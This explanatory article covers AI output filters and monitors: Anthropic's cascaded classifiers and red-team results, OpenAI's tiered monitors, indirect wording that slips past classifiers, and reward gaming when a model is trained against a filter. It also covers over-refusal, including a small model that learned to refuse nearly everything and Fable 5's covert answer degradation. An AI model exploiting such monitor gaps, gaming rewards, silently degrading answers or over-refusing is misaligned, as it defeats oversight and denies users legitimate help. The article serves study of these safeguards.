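In January 2026, Anthropic described a replacement that Cunningham and colleagues call an exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then scores the request and the reply so far together after each new batch of tokens.

To compare it with the older pair, they set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Red-teamers then looked for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

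The red-teamers found 13 such methods in about 695,000 attempts on the older pair and 2 in about 226,000 on the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. Two is a small number to base a rate on. The systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models mattered much. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to read the replies.

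### Averaging over tokens

A filter that scores each token of a 500-token reply has 500 chances to block the reply by mistake, like a set of 500 filters that can each block it. But neighbouring tokens usually get similar scores, so the risk of a false refusal grows more slowly than it would with unrelated filters.

The new system therefore averages a linear probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. The probe is a small classifier that reads the answering model's activations. During training, the system averages the probe's logits instead of its scores, over 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens in a harmless reply have a logit of −3 and one odd token has a logit of 6. The odd token's score is above 0.99, high enough to stop the reply at almost any cutoff. The average logit is (15 × −3 + 6) / 16, or about −2.4, which gives a score of about 0.08.

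In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, so the filter has to store only one number per reply instead of the last 16.

Training had a further difficulty, since each label covers a whole exchange. Two chemistry conversations might begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them might turn to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared paragraph, because half its examples carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token t by how harmful the probe already considers it:

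wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₖ / τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged logit at token t, the sum runs over every token k in the exchange, and τ, set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A token with a logit of 2 counts about 148 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The probe therefore gets almost no penalty for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. In tests on stored attacks, averaging and weighting each reduced the share that got through, and using both worked best.

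### The cascade and the final score

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and a costly one only on what the cheap one flags. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is:

c₁ + e · c₂

The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built used a separate language model for each stage. The first model needed about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together they used 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the compute needed to run the second model on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so the obvious way to save more was to make it smaller. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe that uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

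The probe never refuses anything by itself, unlike the first stage in front of a review band, which refuses the highest scores outright. Its false alarms use only some computing power, so its cutoff can be low. But a harmful exchange that the probe doesn't pass on is missed, however good the second classifier is.

The second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Its verdict doesn't simply replace the probe's. The system adds the two logits with weights:

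z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives one exchange a logit of 1 (a score of 0.73) and the classifier gives it a logit of 3 (0.95). The final logit is 1.9, a score of 0.87. For a second exchange, the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −3, so the final logit is 0.3, a score of 0.57. With a cutoff of 0.8, the filter would stop the first exchange and allow the second, although the probe alone would have stopped the second. A filter that blocked an exchange when either score was above the cutoff would have stopped both.

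Adding the probe to a separate classifier helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from red teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's rankings agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, which used more compute. The probe and the classifiers were trained on similar data, so the difference probably arises because the probe uses activations as input while the classifiers use text.

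Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they reported results on, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier, so the bias is probably small for that pair. Used alone, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### Anthropic's measurements

The table gives the figures Cunningham and colleagues report for the four designs, with the computing cost of the older pair set at 100.

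| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses by far the least compute, but it would refuse about 500 of every million requests, while the cascade of two language models would refuse about 360.

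The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. It ran on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop in refusals by comparing this rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. The 0.38% came from classifiers trained on a different set of rules and tested on older traffic. The 0.073% is probably the fairer baseline, because it comes from a version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues trained and calibrated for this comparison.

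Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all production queries refused. If some of the 500 refusals per million queries were correct, the false refusal rate is lower than 0.05%. Nobody can calculate the filter's precision without knowing how many were correct.

The red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. If the system were as weak as the older pair, that many attempts would have found 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result suggests an improvement but could be luck. No method got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model.

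Results also depend heavily on who is attacking the system. The paid red-teamers also found no method that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. All the figures in the table are Anthropic's own measurements.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks for topic instead of harm. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier decides whether the content concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute runs only if it does. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, in which the first tier flags biology and cybersecurity content and the second is a model trained to reason about safety.

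A topic classifier used alone would refuse the student's question about how influenza enters a cell. In a cascade, the question's high topic score only sends it to the reasoning monitor, which can let it through. The drawback is that all biology homework then goes to the monitor, which uses more compute, whereas a first stage trained on harm can let most of it through without the monitor.

The recall of a two-tier system is the first tier's recall multiplied by the second tier's recall on the harmful conversations passed to it. In an invented example, if a topic classifier passed 95% of harmful biology conversations to a reasoning monitor, and the monitor caught 85% of those, the system would catch about 81%. Improving the monitor alone could not raise the total above 95%.

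OpenAI has since added classifiers that read the model's activations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these classifiers run in sensitive domains on Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the family, and can stop an unsafe answer as the model writes it. NeuralTrust adds that a suspicious pattern pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI also scans certain conversations in real time and looks for unsafe patterns across several conversations.

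OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The increase could mean higher recall, more false refusals or both, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users.

### Overlap with the model's own refusals

Even a single filter works in combination with the answering model, which refuses some requests by itself. The filter adds protection only when it stops a harmful request that the model would have answered. Ordinary recall doesn't measure this added protection, because it counts all harmful requests equally, whether or not the model would have refused them.

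For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to write three versions of each, which asked for the same thing indirectly, directly or bluntly. Karne sent each version to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

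Karne then ran seven classifiers on the same texts, each with a cutoff that blocked 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The table shows their recall on the indirect versions.

| Classifier | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |
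| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |

The three classifiers that read Gemma's activations instead of the text, Latent Guard and the two probes, have some of the widest gaps. Llama Guard 3 added little as a filter. It flagged 15% of all the indirect requests, so if its errors were unrelated to Gemma's, it would have caught about 51 of the 340 that Gemma answered, but it caught only about 14.

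Karne checked whether Gemma was answering milder requests, which a classifier could reasonably score lower. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 86% of the requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer version. In each of eight categories of harm, the four guard models together caught more of the refused requests than of the answered ones. The pattern also held for a second answering model, Qwen3-32B, although gpt-oss-safeguard showed almost no gap between refused and answered requests on the indirect versions. All the requests were single messages in English, so results could differ in longer conversations.

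The classifiers and the model both seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text, the share of answered requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%.

Adding more classifiers helped very little. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer version, the best single classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 through. The best pair, which blocked a request if either classifier flagged it, let 108 through but also blocked 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate of false refusals, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let 116 through. When Karne limited each combination to 1% false refusals, the best pair let 163 through and all seven classifiers together let 184 through. Averaging two classifiers' rankings, as Anthropic's system averages logits, beat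 the best single classifier for only one of the 21 pairs, which let 133 through.

Karne attributes this to shared misses, but the limit on false refusals probably matters more. To keep their combined false refusals within 1%, both classifiers need higher cutoffs, and each then misses requests it would have caught alone. Fifteen of the 21 pairs did miss more of the 344 requests together than unrelated errors would predict, but the excess was never more than 23 requests and was close to zero for several pairs. The 344 requests are all softly worded ones that Gemma answers, so looking only at them removes part of what makes the classifiers' errors overlap.

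Retraining helped more than stacking. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings. Its recall on unseen indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%, but it now flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data cut that to 1.1% and lowered recall to 89%. The retrained model still flagged 9.4% of harmless questions that contain violent words, such as how to kill a computer process, while the original flagged 0.4%.

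### Training the model to suit the filter

When an operator can also train the answering model, a common approach is to train it to write replies that the filter is less likely to block. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this tends to produce replies just below the cutoff, where the filter is most often wrong. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards replies that the filter confidently scores as either safe or unsafe.

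Their argument starts from what a reply is worth. Let t be the probability that it is unsafe, u its value to the user and λ the cost of blocking a safe reply. If a harmful reply costs 1, the expected value is:

u − t, if the filter shows the reply

−(1 − t) · λ, if the filter blocks it

With a cutoff of 0.5, u = 0.5 and λ = 1, an allowed reply with t = 0.1 is worth 0.4, and one with t = 0.45 is worth 0.05. A blocked reply with t = 0.55 is worth −0.45, and one with t = 0.9 is worth −0.1. On both sides, a reply's value falls as t gets closer to the cutoff.

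For training, Ball and Haupt used a simpler reward:

R = u − t, if t is below 0.5

R = u + t, if t is 0.5 or above

The paper describes this simpler reward as the same as the expected value with λ at 1, apart from constants and the added u. But the constants matter, because the simpler reward omits a −1 only for blocked replies. If two replies are equally useful, one with t at 0.9 gets u + 0.9 and one with t at 0.1 gets u − 0.1, so the reward is higher for the reply that the filter will block. The helpfulness score u and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model may limit this effect.

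They trained four models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, a mixture of attacks, harmful questions and ordinary instructions. Llama Guard 2 supplied t, and a separate model trained on human preferences supplied u. GPT-4.1 rated each model's replies to 1,000 new prompts before and after training, with a filter in place both times.

| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
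|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models. Helpfulness changed little, and only the gains for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma were statistically significant. The baseline was the original models, not models trained in the usual way to avoid being blocked, so any extra safety training could account for some of the improvement.

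Ball and Haupt also tried training without the helpfulness score, with a reward of −t below the cutoff and −(1 − t) above it. The three larger models did about as well as before. The smallest began to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. A model can get a high reward by refusing, because the filter confidently scores refusals as safe.

Another risk of training against a filter is that the model learns to write harmful replies that that particular filter confidently scores as safe. The lower harmfulness ratings from GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. Because the reward uses Llama Guard 2 and a cutoff of 0.5, an operator who later changes either may have to retrain the answering model.

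## What happens to a request above the cutoff

When a request scores above the cutoff, the operator can refuse it, send it to a weaker model, answer it without the dangerous detail, ask a person to check it, or act against the account that sent it. The best cutoff depends on the response, because some responses burden legitimate users more than others, and some prevent more harm.

A refusal leaves the nurse with no answer while her patient waits. A weaker model could probably help her just as well, since hospital reference books contain the answer. A partial answer might leave out the lethal dose and tell her to call a poison centre. A human reviewer might take ten minutes that she doesn't have. If the operator closed the hospital's account, all her colleagues would lose the assistant too.

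The cost rule still works if C_false stands for the loss the response causes a legitimate user and C_miss for the harm it prevents. In the invented figures below, a full answer to a harmful request does 90 units of harm.

| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Harm prevented | Use it when the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Partial answer | 4 | 80 | About 5% |
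| Human review | 2 | 88 | About 2% |
| Fallback to a weaker model | 1 | 80 | About 1% |
| Closing the account | 1,000 | 250 | 80% |

Fallback has the lowest cutoff here because it barely inconveniences legitimate users and still prevents most of the harm. But if the weaker model's answer to a harmful request did 89 units of harm, fallback would prevent only 1 unit and its cutoff would rise to 50%. Closing an account prevents more than 90 units because it also stops later requests, but the operator needs to be much surer before closing one.

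### Fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic uses fallback for Claude Fable 5. According to the *System Card* (2026), the web, desktop and mobile apps send a flagged request to the newest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and show the user which model answered. Developers using Anthropic's Messages API get a refusal by default, but they can resend the request to another model themselves or set Anthropic's servers to do it automatically.

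Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, give some idea of how much fallback helps. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model without these safeguards. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, the filter intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If those trials had ended in refusals that earned no credit, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, below the 82.7% Opus 4.8 scored by itself.

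Fallback also let Anthropic set a very broad filter for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August 2026, but Fable 5 still fell back to Opus 5 for virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

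Legitimate research in these fields can look just like preparation for an attack. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also believes that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else, so missing a harmful request could be catastrophic.

Fallback to a weaker model makes sense only if that model stays weaker at the dangerous task. If a new Opus model is much better at biology than earlier ones, sending requests to it prevents less harm. Opus models should still refuse the worst requests, because Anthropic runs its older classifiers for chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models.

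### Partial answers and safe completions

A filter can stop or divert a request, but it can't write a partial answer, so the answering model has to learn to write one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this by judging whether its replies were safe instead of whether requests deserved an answer.

"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" argues that refusal training makes a model too sensitive to wording. In its example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 was asked twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although the information was equally dangerous. GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the neutral version. It referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers'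 data and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

The training starts with example replies of three types: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance when the details would be dangerous, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives when even general guidance would be unsafe. The model then practises on more requests and gets a reward for each reply:

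r = h · s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Suppose full instructions score h = 1 and s = 0.1, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and general guidance scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give general guidance.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. It now has to judge whether its reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, it can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with instructions.

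Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions made replies to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. The safety gains from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking were larger, at 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. But those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method.

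Human reviewers also compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Rated more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The unsafe replies that remained were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

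The automated helpfulness scores are less convincing. On malicious requests in the controlled experiment, safe completions raised helpfulness by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety advice scores 2, so adding advice to refusals could account for much of that gain. OpenAI ran all the tests itself, and prompts from ordinary ChatGPT users are weak evidence of how well the method resists determined attackers.

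Yuan and colleagues still want the model to refuse outright when a user states a clear intention to do harm. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give him even general information that it would give to anyone else. In the controlled experiment, the model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained model on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less serious. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps refusals and steers the model towards explaining them and suggesting alternatives.

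### Repeated flags and loss of access

Repeated high scores from the same account are more suspicious than a single one, which may be a mistake. OpenAI sorts API requests to GPT-5 into risk levels. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's guide still described this process for GPT-5, although its sample code used a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

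OpenAI can also act against one end user instead of the whole organisation. For this, it recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code that represents a user without revealing who they are. OpenAI's mildest measure is to hold back a reply while it runs further checks, and the user gets the reply only if it passes. When OpenAI is highly certain that a violation occurred, it blocks the identifier from its models completely.

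OpenAI may currently restrict or block identifiers over risky or suspicious biological or chemical activity. It says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a wrongful block is far more serious than a false refusal. Developers also have to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because the whole organisation could lose access after repeated violations.

Counting a user's flags works well if false flags are independent of each other. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests. The chance that a user who sends 100 legitimate requests gets at least three flags is then only about 0.015%. But a toxicologist asks about poisons every day, and a filter that wrongly flags one of her questions will probably flag the next. She could reach a limit that an ordinary user would almost never reach by chance. Large customers could also reach the limit if it is a fixed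 number. With the same filter, a hospital that sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day would get about 10 false flags each day.

A person could tell the toxicologist from a poisoner more easily by reading the conversations than by relying on a count. Such reviews usually happen after the reply, when nobody is waiting, so the company has to keep the conversations. Anthropic requires them to be kept by default in its programme for security professionals, where staff review flags raised by its automated systems.

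### Verified access

An operator who knows who is asking can use different cutoffs for different people. Suppose a request for a software exploit has a 10% chance of being harmful when it comes from the general public, or odds of 1 to 9. If the ratio of malicious to legitimate senders is a hundred times lower among verified security professionals, the odds for the same request fall to 1 to 900, or about 0.1%. A filter with a 1% cutoff would stop the request from a member of the public but allow it from a verified professional.

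In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its output classifiers after individually checking their organisations and security practices. It now has a formal scheme with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*, which it revised in October 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
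| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but lacks recognised accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two testers with security certifications and provide evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. It prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent in every tier. It also warns that the classifiers may still block permitted work.

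Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards in a similar way. IntuitionLabs, which sells services to the life sciences industry, described the program as invite-only in September 2026. A later Anthropic product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, invites researchers to apply. Access through the cyber program doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, so a researcher who works in both fields needs both approvals.

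OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI fine-tuned for defensive security work with fewer restrictions. This fine-tuning can also make the model itself refuse less often.

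These rules shut out some people with legitimate work. An independent researcher can get Defense Access from Anthropic but not Red Team Access, so even a skilled one can't use Anthropic's models to develop exploits. Someone without suitable identity documents can't join at all. In mid-2026, ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with the checks banks run on their customers. Banks look for behaviour that departs from a customer's normal pattern and apply extra scrutiny to high-risk customers. In its view, Anthropic treats people who do offensive security work as the high-risk customers, and it's unclear whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from legal liability.

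Security companies also object that criminals face no such restrictions, according to SecurityBrief. This is a strong argument for making verification quick and widely available, but a weaker one for removing the filter, because the other tools criminals can use may be less capable than the model behind it. An identity check also can't show what someone intends to do, and an attacker could steal an approved account. That is probably why Anthropic also requires stronger login security and keeps data to monitor for misuse.

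### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards gave users no sign that it had acted. For requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer instead of refusing or falling back. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, shifting the model's activations or making small changes to its weights. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

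Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later gave a national security reason as well. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it didn't want adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips.

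Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and builds open models, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is misaligned, meaning it doesn't do what its user intends. He could no longer trust it for his own work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* adds the concern that a researcher who tested the model on AI development couldn't tell whether a poor result reflected the model's ability or the safeguard. When the fallback is visible, testers can count the affected trials, as Anthropic did on Terminal-Bench.

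Anthropic reversed the decision the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard for its limits, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic thought it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and cause very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the new classifiers.

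Anthropic's point about probing is sound, since an attacker learns from every visible refusal that an attempt has failed. But a hidden safeguard makes each false positive much more harmful. An engineer who is refused can use another tool, but might build on a deliberately weakened answer for days. Hiding the safeguard may also do less to stop its intended targets than Anthropic hoped. Experts at rival laboratories could notice that the answers were poor, though a student probably couldn't.

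Making the safeguard visible didn't settle whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* treats withholding new capabilities from AI research as a separate cause of outrage, but notes that Anthropic said it was targeting only part of that research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying that use to everyone else. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

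## Legitimate requests that are refused

Some false refusals happen because the classifier misreads a request, and others because the request doesn't contain the facts that would show it is harmless. Better training can fix misreadings, but it can't supply missing facts. In other cases, the classifier applies the policy correctly, but the policy is too broad.

### Alarming words with harmless meanings

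A classifier may give a harmless request a high harm score if it contains a word, such as "kill" or "shoot", that appeared mostly in violent training examples. For example, a system administrator may ask how to kill a frozen process, or a photographer may ask how to shoot a bride against a bright window. The rest of each sentence makes clear that the request is harmless.

These errors are the easiest to remove, because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. Developers can add harmless sentences with the same words to the training data, as Markov and colleagues did for "black". But the errors can come back when developers retrain a classifier for another purpose, as happened when Karne trained Qwen3Guard to catch softly worded harmful requests.

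### Sensitive topics and ordinary reasons

The day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" The filter passed the question to a weaker model. By the time the journalist's article appeared, Fable 5 answered the same question normally.

The question has one obvious meaning and no alarming words, but it is about biology, and Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions at launch. The same filter could block questions from a patient trying to understand a blood test or a student revising for an exam.

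Training the classifier further on the same policy wouldn't help these people. The developer has to narrow the policy and label new examples under it. A policy that is too broad can also hide the problem from the developer's own tests. If it prohibits all of biology, refusing "What is protein?" counts as correct, and the measured false positive rate can be close to zero while the classifier refuses almost everything biology students ask. To detect this, someone has to label requests by whether an answer would do harm, regardless of the policy.

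### Purposes that the text does not reveal

Suppose 1,000 people send the nurse's exact question about painkillers, and one of them is a poisoner. A classifier that reads only the text must give them all the same score, however well it is trained. The most accurate score is 0.001, the true share of harmful senders. If the cutoff is higher than that, everyone gets an answer, including the poisoner. Otherwise, the 999 people with legitimate reasons are refused along with the poisoner.

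Filters refuse many legitimate requests from people who work in biology and security. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

A filter needs information beyond the request, such as the earlier conversation or a verified identity, to tell such people apart. Asking people to state their purpose helps only while malicious senders claim a legitimate purpose less often than legitimate senders do. If 90% of both groups say they work in a hospital, the claim doesn't change the odds that a sender is malicious. Malicious senders will probably make such claims more often once they learn that it works.

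The answering models' own refusals are also harder to predict on some topics than on others. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten topics, each request in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 predicted their refusals almost perfectly for hate speech but did worst on weapons. Gondil suggests that this is because people interested in history or chemistry have legitimate reasons to ask about weapons. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 did worst on hate speech and fraud.

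Gondil also measured how consistently each model treated different wordings of the same request. The two Claude models were consistent 87% to 89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was consistent 75% of the time. Someone who is wrongly refused may therefore get an answer by rewording the request.

### Languages, dialects and groups

If a language or dialect is rare in the training data, the classifier has few examples showing that a threatening-sounding phrase is an everyday expression. Labellers who don't speak the dialect may also label it wrongly, and the classifier then learns their mistakes. A group's name can also raise the score if it often appears in hateful texts. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 showed signs of both problems when it flagged a harmless Romanian text and a positive statement containing the word "lesbian".

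The figures below are invented. They show how a single cutoff of 0.8 can affect two groups of users when the classifier scores one group's requests more accurately.

| | Majority language | Minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all legitimate requests | 95% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 3% |
| Recall | 90% | 85% |
| Chance of at least one false refusal in 20 legitimate requests | About 10% | About 46% |

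The filter applies the same rule to everyone, but dialect speakers get six times as many false refusals per request. The operator may never notice. The overall false positive rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 3%, or about 0.6%, which fits comfortably within a budget of 1%. (The last row assumes that false refusals are independent of each other.)

The operator could give the dialect its own cutoff. Suppose raising it to 0.93 lowers the dialect's false positive rate to 0.5%. If the classifier ranks dialect requests poorly, recall might fall from 85% to 60%, giving people with harmful requests a reason to write in the dialect. False positive rates would then be equal, but the filter would protect less against harmful requests in the dialect. Training the classifier on more examples labelled by people who speak the dialect could improve both measures. This could remove most of the inequality, but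 operators with few dialect speakers among their customers may not want to pay for it.

Checking for such a gap takes a fairly large sample. With 200 harmless requests from each group, the operator should expect one false refusal in the majority language and six in the dialect, a difference that chance alone could produce. With 5,000 from each, the expected numbers are 25 and 150. Translated English requests are a poor substitute for real ones because they leave out the expressions that confuse the classifier.

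### XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject

Researchers usually measure false refusals with collections of safe prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, from the Jev study, is an early and still commonly used collection, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe contrasts. For example, a safe question about killing weeds might be contrasted with an unsafe one about killing a neighbour. The unsafe prompts matter because a model that refuses nothing would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

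XSTest consists of handwritten prompts. OR-Bench used a language model to generate about 80,000 prompts, including a subset of about 1,000 hard ones that models often refuse. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argued that the handwritten sets were too easy for newer models and that the generated ones lacked variety and quality control. It introduced a set of 16,000 prompts in 44 categories.

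To make each prompt, the researchers had a language model extract people, places, objects and ideas from a harmful request. A second model used these to write a request that sounded harmful but wasn't, and a third judged whether it was unsafe. The researchers then sent the prompt to a pool of models and kept it only if at least one refused and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. If a prompt failed, the second model tried again using the feedback. For the test set of 1,100 prompts, human annotators chose those that seemed sensitive but had a safe answer in the right context.

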